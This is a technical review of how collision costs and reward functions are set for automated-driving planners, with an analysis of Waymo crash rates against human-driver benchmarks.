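In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng tested inverse reinforcement learning on a simulated highway, where it learned several driving styles from demonstrations. Their method matched the demonstrators' average features, but many different sets of weights can do this. Brian Ziebart and colleagues resolved this ambiguity in 2008 with the maximum-entropy formula, which Markus Kuderer and colleagues used in 2015 to learn individual driving styles. According to Huang and colleagues, Kuderer's team calculated the model's average features from only the best trajectory under the current weights, which simplified the computation but did not account for noise in people's driving.

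Phan-Minh and colleagues at the American company Motional were the first to drive a car through dense city traffic with a planner that used inverse reinforcement learning. They trained a neural network on demonstrations by a skilled driver, taken from a 556-hour Las Vegas dataset. Some features mattered more than others. When the researchers removed time to collision, the simulated collision rate rose from 0.001 to 0.055 and the tailgating rate from 0.015 to 0.070. The demonstrations were the same, but without that feature the network could not learn as easily what the driver had been avoiding.

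In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested how closely a planner matched human driving, but not how safe it was. They learned its cost, which included a term for predicted collisions, from Waymo's recordings of city traffic. In about 70 percent of test scenes, the planner's three highest-ranked trajectories included the one closest to the recorded drive. They did not let the planner control a simulated car or test it in particularly dangerous situations, and they list both as limitations.

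Tomov and colleagues, also at Motional, trained their networks on 1,360 hours of human driving and compared four planners on public roads in Las Vegas. They counted how often the safety driver took over because the car seemed unsafe, and how often the crew noted that it was driving too slowly.

| Planner | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per report of slow driving |
|---|---|---|---|
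| Learned cost with standard candidates | 64 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| The same with a safety filter | 88 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Search with hand-set weights | 116 | 7.7 | No reports |
| Search followed by learned cost | 268 | 17.9 | 134 |

The first planner needed a takeover every 1.4 miles. It learned from expert drivers, who presumably need help far less often, so risk-taking in the demonstrations can't be the main cause of its poor record. Tomov and colleagues attribute that record to the candidates, nearly all of which could be unsuitable in a given situation. When a search supplied better ones, a network trained in much the same way drove more than twelve times as far between takeovers. These results show that a learned cost can work on real roads, but they provide little evidence about how much human risk-taking it passes on.

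The takeovers also don't show how often any of the cars would crash. Simulations suggested that many of them did not prevent a collision. The SHRP 2 volunteers had only about one crash every 15,000 miles, so a test of 268 miles is far too short to tell whether a planner crashes less often than its demonstrators.

More recent planners often combine imitation with practice in simulation. The planner in *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) learned first from human driving and then from a reward for what happened when the car carried out its plans. The original model succeeded in 82.2 percent of tests, and practice raised this to 94.4 percent. An added term, which mainly kept the plans close to recorded human driving, raised it slightly further, to 95.2 percent. This success rate combines several things a car has to get right, so it can't be converted into a crash rate either.

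### Careful demonstrators, passengers' choices or a higher weight

The most direct way to get a more cautious planner is to train it on more cautious driving. Huang, Liu and colleagues used only the paths of Waymo's own vehicles, because these contained no aggressive or unsafe driving. In the made-up example with two equal groups of drivers, keeping only the cautious group raises the weight on closeness from 4.3 to 7.9. But the developer has to decide who counts as cautious. If they keep only drivers with gaps of two seconds or more, that rule largely determines the planner's gap. Selecting drivers by crash history is less circular but doesn't work well over short periods, because much of that history is luck. Careful drivers may also underestimate risk, so selecting them changes the product of b and w without revealing either.

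Developers can also add demonstrations that ordinary driving rarely provides. *OnCue* (2026) gave an existing planner extra training on equal parts recorded driving and demonstrations of how to avoid a hazard in scenes with a blocked view. In 484 new tests, its rate of collision with the hazard was 54.8 percentage points lower than that of a version trained only on recordings. The share of tests in which it responded safely rose from 6.5 percent to only 37.8 percent. The planner also made less progress and touched other road users more often than the other version. Slower driving did not explain the whole improvement, because collisions still fell by 35.1 points in tests where, with no hazard present, the planner traveled at least as far as the other version.

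Basu proposed inferring the weights by showing passengers pairs of trajectories and asking which they prefer, instead of using demonstrations. The exponential formula also works here, with two candidates instead of thirty. The target is then the ride people want, which was more defensive than their own driving in the simulator experiment by Basu and colleagues.

However, each answer contains little information. A choice between two options can at best halve the number of possible sets of weights, so narrowing a thousand sets down to one takes at least ten answers, and more if people are inconsistent. Basu therefore also asked people why they preferred a trajectory, which produced more accurate weights than comparisons alone. She also allowed for preferences that change with the surroundings, such as wanting a longer gap in heavy traffic.

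Asking passengers what they prefer removes some of the errors in demonstrations. Phone use and clumsy steering don't affect the learned weights, and people can ask for a following gap they don't keep when they drive. But a passenger judges risk by what she can see and feel. If two trajectories look alike and one is ten times as likely to end in a crash, we can't learn how she values safety from her choice between them. If she perceives half the difference in risk, the learner again infers half the weight she actually places on avoiding a crash. So her choices are much better evidence about comfort and following distance than about the weight on a collision.

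The third remedy keeps the demonstrations and raises the risk weight afterwards. If the driver at the junction perceives half the actual risk, doubling the learned weight from 750,000 to 1.5 million minutes restores the value she would endorse, and the planner waits. Of the three remedies, only this one directly corrects a known misperception. It is easiest when each feature has its own weight, as in the highway model by Huang, Wu and Lv. The network of Phan-Minh and colleagues has about 88,700 adjustable parameters and lets the features influence one another before it adds up their scores, so doubling one of its final weights wouldn't necessarily double the importance of safety.

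Raising the weight on risk shifts the balance in the same way as lowering the weight on progress. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes a system that refines the output of a learned planner, and reports tests of an extreme case with no reward for progress at all. On 36 test routes, removing that reward reduced collisions from 10 to 2, and from 3.18 to 0.79 per kilometre, but the car finished only 15 routes instead of 22. A smaller change in the weights might have given a better trade-off between collisions and completed routes.

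Developers can also leave the learned cost unchanged and add rules or collision penalties around it. The safety filter in Las Vegas, for example, reduced takeovers but made slow driving about twice as frequent.

A developer needs to know what the result should be to choose how far to raise the weight. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward function without already knowing the true one, and they consider blind trust in the learned result unacceptable for driving. They suggest partial checks, such as comparing the risk a reward function tolerates with a level people find acceptable. For the driver at the junction, the recordings support a weight of 750,000 minutes, but the factor of two has to come from either a measurement of how much risk she perceives or a target for how safe the car should be.

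## Turning a stated safety demand into a collision cost

A survey can supply a target such as "five times as safe as human drivers", but a planner needs a penalty that it can add to a score. Knox and colleagues devised a test that calculates what crash rate a finished reward function would tolerate. Running the calculation backwards gives the penalty for a chosen crash rate.

### When driving scores better than parking

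The test compares a trip that ends in a crash halfway, a car that stays parked, and a completed trip. A sensible reward function scores the crash lowest and the completed trip highest. Setting off is then a gamble between the best and the worst outcome, and it is worth taking only if the chance of success is high enough. The indifference point p is the chance of success at which driving and parking score the same:

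parked = p × completed + (1 − p) × crash

Rearranging gives the number of completed trips per crash at that point:

p / (1 − p) = (parked − crash) / (completed − parked)

The top of the fraction is what a crash loses compared with staying parked, and the bottom is what a completed trip gains. The crashed trip also covers half its distance, so:

km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

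The reward function favors driving over parking for any car that travels farther than this between collisions.

Seven of the nine reward functions from the first section have no such threshold, because they score the crash higher than staying parked. One of them gave 60 points for every tenth of a second at 60 km/h and subtracted 100 for hitting a car. The collision also ended the trip, but the penalty itself was less than the reward for a fifth of a second of driving at that speed.

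Isele and colleagues wrote one of the two reward functions that passed, for a car crossing a junction. It subtracted 10 points for a collision, added 1 for getting across, and subtracted 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues calculated totals of −10.1 points for a crash, −1 for waiting until time ran out, and 0.8 for a successful crossing. Compared with waiting, a crash loses 9.1 points and a crossing gains 1.8, so about five crossings offset one crash. Since the crossing is only 20 metres long, the threshold is 0.11 km per collision. This conversion understates the distance, because drivers usually travel much farther than 20 metres between difficult junctions, but one crash for every five crossings would still be intolerable.

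The strictest of the nine, from a planner called LeTS-Drive, required 1.02 km per collision. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated that a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 would crash about 2,000 times less often than that. So none of the nine required driving even as safe as that teenager's, though one was for a racing game and needn't meet real safety standards.

The result also depends on how the reward function treats a parked car. LeTS-Drive lost 0.1 points every tenth of a second, so staying put for the full two minutes allowed cost 120 points. With a limit of one minute, the same collision penalty would have demanded 3.2 km per collision. (The published appendix prints a crash score of −516, but its value for p fits −2,342, which is what the reward formula gives.)

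### Reward functions since 2021

Later reviews describe how designers build rewards but do not settle how large the collision penalty should be. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes hand-set collision penalties and finds that no safety standard defines safety in a way a reward function could use. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts reward terms by purpose, such as safety or comfort.

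The test also applies to newer work. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) gave a planner up to 100 points for completing its route and subtracted 1 for a collision, which also ended the trip. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gave agents 1 point for reaching their goal and subtracted 0.75 for a collision. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) gave −1 for a collision and otherwise scored the trip by the share of the route completed. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gave 25 points for arriving and subtracted 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.

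| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed trip | Completed trips per crash at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues | 49 | 0 | 100 | None, crash preferred |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, hitting a vehicle | −10 | 0 | 25 | 0.4 |
| *Building reliable sim driving agents* | −0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| *CorrectionPlanner* | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second row leaves out small rewards for speed and progress. Including them would make crashing look slightly better. The third assumes that the crash ends the trip, although the simulated cars could continue after a collision. A car that crashed once and still reached its goal would score 0.25, more than a parked one. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) also fails the test. It gives 1.5 points per unit of progress and subtracts 5 for a collision, so if the unit is a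 metre, a car makes up for the penalty in less than four metres.

These few examples can't show how common the problem is, and a reward function that fails the test can still train a good driver. In the reward of Jaeger and colleagues, a completed trip scores far above a crash, so the reward favors avoiding a crash whenever the planner can. The low penalty matters when some risk is unavoidable. With 1 percent of the route left, the planner loses only 2 points out of 100 if it collides.

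Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small because a planner crashes constantly early in training, and a heavy penalty would teach it not to set off. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) shows this problem in an earlier method that relied on a sparse collision penalty. The car had a low collision rate in training only because it had learned to stay almost stationary.

Knox and colleagues anticipated this objection. They suggest starting with a planner that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. Another approach is to train a single network to drive under many different penalties. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) did this by drawing the collision weight at random between 0 and 1, and it also scaled the penalty with speed.

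### The penalty for a car five times as safe

To work backwards from a safety demand, suppose that a completed 10 km trip scores 1, staying parked scores 0, and a crash scores −C. Driving and staying parked then score the same on average when the car completes C trips per crash. If human drivers have one collision every 500,000 km, a round number chosen for illustration, a car has to complete about 50,000 trips per crash to match them, so C has to be about 50,000. Demanding a car five times as safe, with one collision every 2.5 million km, requires a C of about 250,000.

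These numbers are easier to judge in units of time. If completing the trip is worth 20 minutes to the passenger, a C of 50,000 makes a collision as bad as losing a million minutes. At the junction in the first section, a planner with this penalty would score waiting a minute the same as taking a one-in-a-million risk of collision to avoid the wait. With a C of 250,000, it would wait.

The C needed for a given safety standard depends on the length of the trip. If the planner also gets 1 point for a 2 km trip, a C of 50,000 sets a standard of only 100,000 km per collision on that trip. To keep the same standard for every trip, a developer has to make the reward grow with distance or make the penalty larger for short trips.

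Penalties of this size would also require a lot of training, because a car that just met the stricter standard would crash, and so incur the penalty, only once in 2.5 million km. Simulation can provide the distance. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a system called GigaFlow accumulates 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in ten days, enough for about 640 crashes at that rate.

### What the penalty does to the following distance

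The threshold says when driving is better than parking. It doesn't say how to drive, as a simple model of following distance shows. Suppose that each extra second of headway adds the same amount to the planner's cost, because other cars cut in or the trip takes longer, and that the risk of a crash falls as the headway h grows:

cost = a × h + w × risk(h)

Here a is the cost of one second of headway and w is the weight on risk. The planner chooses the headway at which the cost of adding slightly more equals the value of the resulting reduction in risk. Suppose this headway is 1.2 seconds and the developer wants to cut the risk to a fifth of its current level.

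If risk falls as exp(−h/0.5), with h in seconds, each extra 0.8 seconds of headway cuts the risk fivefold, so the headway has to grow to about 2.0 seconds. At the best headway, the remaining risk equals 0.5 × a/w, so the weight w has to be five times as large. If risk falls as 1/h² instead, the headway has to grow by the square root of 5, to about 2.7 seconds. The required weight grows with the cube of the headway, so it has to be about 11 times as large. A developer who raised the weight only fivefold, in line with the change in C from 50,000 to 250,000, would reduce the risk by a factor of 2.9.

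Both curves are illustrative rather than based on crash data. But they show that the same fivefold demand can lead to different gaps and weights, depending on how quickly extra room reduces risk. The car might not need a longer gap if better reactions made it five times less likely to crash at every headway.

With the old weight, however, such a car would follow more closely, as explained in the previous section. On the exponential curve, it would shorten its gap from 1.2 seconds to 0.4, which would return the risk to its original level, so the better reactions would improve traffic flow but not safety. On the other curve, it would follow at 0.7 seconds, and its risk would fall by 41 percent instead of 80 percent.

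A developer can prevent this by rewarding a safe headway directly, one of the reward terms listed in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. But Knox and colleagues advise designers to reward outcomes rather than ways of achieving them. They judge that 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed rewarded particular driving behavior, and they warn that this can backfire. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Similarly, a reward for headway could make a car brake to widen the gap ahead when the greater danger is behind it.

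### A human driver as the alternative to riding

The test compares driving with staying parked. Survey respondents who ask for a car five times as safe are comparing it with human driving, which changes what their answer implies about C.

In the example with one human collision every 500,000 km, a 10 km trip has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of ending in a crash. With a C of 250,000, the human-driven trip has an expected score of about 1 − 5, or −4, which is worse than staying at home. Under this penalty, people shouldn't drive at all. Anyone who knows this risk, acts on her preferences and still drives must have a C below 50,000.

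With any positive C, the same person should also prefer an automated car that is even slightly safer than her own driving, if the trips are otherwise equal, so C alone can't explain why she demands one five times as safe. She may consider a crash caused by software five times as bad as one she causes herself. Or she may dislike or distrust being driven by a machine, which lowers the value of every ride. With a C of 50,000, she would ask for a car five times as safe if this dislike cancelled 80 percent of the value of the trip.

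The right planner depends on which explanation is true. If crashes caused by software are worse to her, the collision penalty should be five times as large. If she dislikes the ride or doubts the safety claims, a larger penalty doesn't address either concern, and may add delays that she also dislikes. In taxi experiments by Liu and colleagues, people trusted a machine less and feared it more than an equally safe human driver, which suggests that at least some of the demand comes from such dislike or doubt.

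### Crashes that the penalty can't prevent

A fleet's crash rate also depends on things outside the reward function. A planner can account only for the risks it detects, so if the cameras miss a pedestrian, even a very large penalty for hitting her has no effect.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) estimates the risk of an accident when driving software, including its safety monitor, sometimes fails in hazardous situations. With a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of an accident over 9,100 hours of operation exceeds 3 percent in the worst case. Lowering only the failure rate to 1 in a million brings that chance well below 1 percent.

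The crash rate also depends on how other drivers behave. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tested planners that had learned by driving among copies of themselves. The planners caused few collisions among such copies but did much worse among cars that followed a standard traffic model, both with a simple reward and with a more complex one that also covered comfort and lane position. A developer who adjusted C until the simulated crash rate looked right could therefore get a different rate on real roads.

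The developer must also decide what counts as a crash. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports that human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco had one crash of any kind every 15,414 miles, and one with a meaningful risk of injury every 85,027 miles. For a 10 km trip, C must be about 2,500 to match the first rate and about 13,700 to match the second. The choice of definition changes C by a factor of 5.5, more than the survey demand does. The penalty must apply to the same kind of crash as the rate used to set it. Separate penalties for minor bumps and serious injuries would avoid treating them as equally bad.

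### Limiting risk instead of weighing it

A planner can also cap the probability of a collision and choose the lowest-cost trajectory that stays below the cap. Engineers call this limit a chance constraint. In the following-distance example, the developer would set the cap at a fifth of the original risk, and the planner would choose a headway of 2.0 or 2.7 seconds, depending on the curve. The developer would not have to work out whether the weight should be 5 or 11 times as large.

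A cap can also select driving styles that no weight would. Suppose a planner can complete a trip in 20 minutes with 10 crashes per million trips, in 26 minutes with 5, or in 30 minutes with none. If the cost is the minutes plus w times the crashes per million trips, the middle option beats the fast one only when w is above 1.2, and beats the slow one only when w is below 0.8. No weight satisfies both conditions, but a cap of 5 crashes per million trips selects the middle option. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) look for driving styles that are each best under some weighted sum of the objectives, which would leave out an option like the middle one.

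A developer who uses a fleet-wide target as a cap has to divide it among individual moments. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) does this for encounters with pedestrians. It sets a minimum average time between accidents for each level of severity, then uses the frequency of encounters to calculate the highest acceptable chance of an impact per encounter. If the target were one accident per million hours and the car met a pedestrian once an hour, that chance would be one in a million.

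*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) limits the chance of a collision at each time step instead. Dividing a fleet target this finely produces probabilities so small that they are very hard to estimate accurately. At 50 km/h, a car that crashes once every 2.5 million km drives for 50,000 hours between crashes. If it checks its risk ten times a second and is always at the limit, the limit has to be about 1 in 1.8 billion per check.

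Errors in these estimates also do more harm with a cap than with a weight learned from demonstrations. A learned weight cancels a constant error in the risk model if the planner uses the same model (see the previous section). A cap taken from a survey or a crash record doesn't cancel the error, so if the model understates every risk tenfold, a car driving at the cap will crash ten times as often as intended. *U-OBCA* (2026) addresses part of the problem by enforcing its cap even if the true distribution of positions differs somewhat from the assumed one. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) limits the chance of entering a safety margin around another vehicle, so a violation doesn't necessarily mean a crash.

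A cap on risk ignores what taking the risk achieves. A planner with only a cap would take the maximum allowed risk to save one second, but would refuse to exceed it slightly to save ten minutes. The planner also needs a rule for when every option exceeds the cap. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) allows a trajectory above its "maximum acceptable risk" only if there is no alternative. In its example, the car must stay behind a cyclist if overtaking would be too risky.

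Developers can combine a cap, which rules out the worst trajectories, with a weight, which helps choose among the rest. Either can take severity into account. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) treats risk as a combination of a collision's likelihood and the harm it would do. It cites earlier work in which limiting risk led to driving comparable to that of humans, but only in scenes where no other road users were moving. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) describes planners that minimize conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst few percent of outcomes. This puts more emphasis on rare disasters than an ordinary average does.

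### Putting a price on every outcome

Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money, so that a developer can add them up without choosing weights. The score would be the expected change in net profit for everyone the trip affects, including other road users. Outcomes without a market price would be priced by what people are willing to pay, as the risk of death already is through the value of a statistical life. Knox and colleagues knew of no automated-driving planner trained this way.

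*Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2024) takes a similar approach with a simulated truck on 2.2 km of motorway. The reward added 2.78 euros of revenue for arriving and subtracted the cost of electricity, the driver's wages, and 1,000 euros for a collision. An ideal trip made a profit of 0.46 euros. If a truck that never sets out scores zero, the indifference test gives about 4,700 km per collision, more than twice the figure for the drunk teenager.

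The truck did not learn to drive properly with these prices. It averaged 2.4 m/s and reached its destination in 3.6 percent of runs. When the researchers multiplied the revenue by 36, the truck averaged 18.2 m/s and arrived in 98.8 percent of runs. But the larger revenue lowered the threshold to about 24 km per collision.

The truck crawled partly because it hadn't learned to drive well. At the original prices, and leaving out penalties for near-collisions, it lost about 37 euros per run, mostly because it still crashed or left the road in 3 percent of runs. The faster truck did so in 0.8 percent of runs and would have lost only about 9 euros. Standing still for the full 500 seconds would have cost about 7 euros in wages, so at those prices even the faster truck would have lost less by not setting off. This supports Knox and colleagues' suggestion to improve the driving first and keep the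 true penalty, because a truck that crashes or leaves the road on one short trip in 125 shouldn't be in service.

The price of 1,000 euros is also far too low for their proposal. It covers only the part of an insurance claim that the truck's owner pays, not the insurer's share or the harm to anyone else. In their 2026 experiment, Pathare and colleagues kept this price but gave safety, time and energy separate weights that an operator can change after training. Their safety score combines the collision penalty with a reward of 4.41 euros for arriving, so changing the safety weight scales both, and one crash still cancels out about 227 arrivals.

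A fuller estimate of the cost of a collision could include the official American value of a statistical life, $14.2 million. Suppose that one collision in 200 kills someone and that injuries and damage add $29,000 on average. A collision then costs $100,000. If a 10 km trip is worth $5 more than staying at home, C is 20,000 and the threshold is 200,000 km per collision, which is less strict than the human rate of one per 500,000 km in the earlier example. A collision would have to cost $1.25 million for the threshold to be five times as strict as that human rate. The share of fatal collisions, the other damage and the value of the trip are made up, but a developer with real figures could calculate how much the collision cost implied by the survey demand exceeds the cost based on the official value of a life.

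## Automated vehicles on public roads: driving style, crashes and public response

A fleet's actual crash rate can be measured only on public roads, and it may differ from the rate implied by its planner's collision penalty. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several American cities and publishes how far its cars travel without anyone at the wheel. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that other companies publish little or nothing about their distances, so outsiders can't work out their crash rates.

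### Waymo's crashes per mile

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta with those of human drivers in the same areas, and includes crashes that someone else caused.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Safety multiple |
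|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 5.6 |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 5.5 |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 22 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 19 |

Some of these multiples are much more certain than others. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes over a distance in which average human drivers would have had about 1,024. Those counts are large enough to narrow the multiple to between roughly 4.8 and 6.5, allowing for chance. The multiple in the last row is based on about three crashes, compared with an expected 58, so it could be anywhere from 7 to 90. The multiple for injuries also varies by city, from 2.9 in Los Angeles to 10 in San Francisco.

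Most of the avoided injury crashes with other vehicles would have happened at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 instead of an expected 404. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, had found a similar reduction of 96 percent over the first 56.7 million miles, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent. The percentage reduction in injury crashes is smallest for rear-end crashes, of which Waymo's cars had 88 instead of an expected 169. These now make up about half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, compared with a sixth for human drivers.

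### Building the human benchmark

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police records and official estimates of distance driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Crashes are more frequent in dense districts, so it weights each part of a city by the distance its own cars drive there. The rate counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because an average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Dividing the number of crashes by the distance all vehicles drive would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

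The largest correction is for crashes not reported to police. American road-safety officials estimate that about 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate it uses for comparison by almost half. Without this correction, the multiple for injuries would be 3.8 instead of 5.6. Some correction is fair, since Waymo has to report every alleged injury to NHTSA. But the 32 percent is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that it may not fit every city. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that crash rates per mile aren't comparable unless the benchmark also matches the geography and operating conditions.

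Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, avoided the correction. They read the reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident. They disregarded damage to expensive sensors and counted doubtful cases as reportable. Of 736 incidents involving all companies, they judged 159 reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles.

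| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Waymo hits the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Waymo hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

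The first row corresponds to a multiple of 3.1 and the second to 5.3. The second multiple is close to Waymo's own figure of 5.6, even though the two studies counted very different numbers of injuries. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, well under half of Waymo's benchmark. They also counted fewer injuries for Waymo, partly because they assumed a complaint of pain was unlikely to lead to a police report if the person then left the scene.

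The two studies use very different human benchmarks for San Francisco, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's comparison and 1.27 in the IIHS one. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this difference. Much of the rest probably arises because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. As a result, Waymo's cars are 10 times as safe as human drivers in one comparison and 4 times as safe in the other. For all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, the IIHS reduction is only 35 percent. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that this figure may simply reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable.

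The IIHS study uses independent methods, but it relies on the distances Waymo publishes and on accident descriptions written by the companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with those descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but a language model that read only the descriptions recognized this in only 7 of them. Human readers may do better, but the wording could mislead them in the same way.

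### Empty cars, old cars and drunk drivers

About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. A fleet that drives many miles without passengers will have fewer injury crashes even if it crashes just as often, because an empty car has no occupants to injure. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28 percent of those involving driverless vehicles and 66 percent of those involving human drivers. When Jang included only driverless vehicles with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44 percent, which narrowed the gap by about 42 percent.

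The IIHS figures allow a rough correction for empty cars. People were hurt, or may have been, in 6 of the 31 crashes with an empty Waymo car and 15 of the 33 with an occupied one. If the crashes with empty cars had involved injuries as often as those with occupied cars, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21, and the injury multiple of 5.3 would have fallen to about 3.8. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injuries. This is a good argument that empty cars don't explain most of the difference.

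Critics also object, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), that comparing new, sensor-laden vehicles with the average car mainly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data suggest otherwise. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 percent fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The rate of claims for human drivers was therefore 12.5 times Waymo's overall and 10 times Waymo's in the newer cars. According to Waymo, emergency braking roughly halves only the crashes in which a car hits the one ahead, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would reduce the total by about an eighth.

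The benchmark also includes people who were drunk, tired or on the phone. Teoh and colleagues consider this legitimate because it reflects how people really drive, but they add that beating this average doesn't make a fleet "safe". In some simulations, Waymo uses a stricter comparison with a sober driver who is looking at the hazard. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how far they drive. In the made-up example from the first section, the average driver crashed 1.72 times as often as a sober one. On that assumption, a car with 5.6 times fewer injury crashes than average would have about 3.3 times fewer than a sober driver.

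### How the multiples compare with what people ask for

In the surveys by Liu and colleagues, people wanted a multiple of about 2.4 to 4 for injuries, 3.5 for property damage and 5 for deaths. Waymo's multiple for injuries is above 2.4 in both its own figures and the IIHS's, and either of the corrections above would bring it close to 4. For all police-reportable crashes, many of which cause only damage, the IIHS multiple of 3.1 is slightly below 3.5, but the difference is well within the margin of error. These comparisons are rough because the survey multiples compare two rates that people called acceptable, while the fleet multiples compare two real crash rates.

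Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main cause of only 10 of its 64 crashes. Without those 10, the multiple for all police-reportable crashes would still have been only 3.8. A higher multiple would require other drivers to make fewer mistakes, or Waymo's car to get better at avoiding them.

Waymo has not driven enough miles to reliably compare its rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so they would have had about six in the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven. A fleet five times as safe would have had one or two. At least one person has died after a collision with a Waymo car. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes how a motorcyclist hit the back of one in September 2025, fell into the road and was struck by another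 car, whose driver fled. If that remained the only death, Waymo would need a total of about 1.1 billion miles to show a fivefold reduction with 95 percent confidence. At the spring 2026 pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, that would take another four years.

Waymo simulated how its software would have handled fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results make a large reduction in deaths plausible, but they come from the company's own reconstructions and cover only crashes that human drivers caused, so they leave out any kind of crash that only software would cause.

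The reductions also apply only to the places and conditions in which Waymo drives. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and none of the cities in the comparison gets much snow. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

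### Cautious cars in human traffic

Early tests suggested that automated cars drove in ways that surprised other people. *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times* looked at twelve crashes, all at low speed near junctions, and found the automated car at fault in only one, where it wrongly predicted that another vehicle would give way. In most of the others, the other driver seems to have expected the automated car to behave differently. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* covers reports from September 2014 to March 2017. The most common crash was a conventional car running into the back of an automated one, which happened about twice as often as comparable rear-end collisions between conventional cars.

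The large share of rear-end crashes in automated vehicle reports could have explanations other than excess caution. Companies had to report every contact, however minor, while many human drivers never report a bump. A car that rarely hits anything will also be hit from behind in a larger share of its crashes, even if other vehicles hit it no more often than they hit human-driven cars.

Rates per mile avoid the second problem, and they don't show that cautious driving leads to more rear-end crashes. In the IIHS study, drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, although chance could explain the difference. If Waymo's driving style provokes rear-end crashes, something else about its driving must prevent at least as many.

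That conclusion covers only crashes serious enough to report to the police. Across all companies, Teoh and colleagues excluded 209 of the 262 rear-end incidents as too minor. Needless stops in slow traffic would mostly cause minor bumps like these, and police records contain no comparable count for human drivers. Waymo estimates that 41 percent of its reported collisions changed the speed of either vehicle by less than 1 mph.

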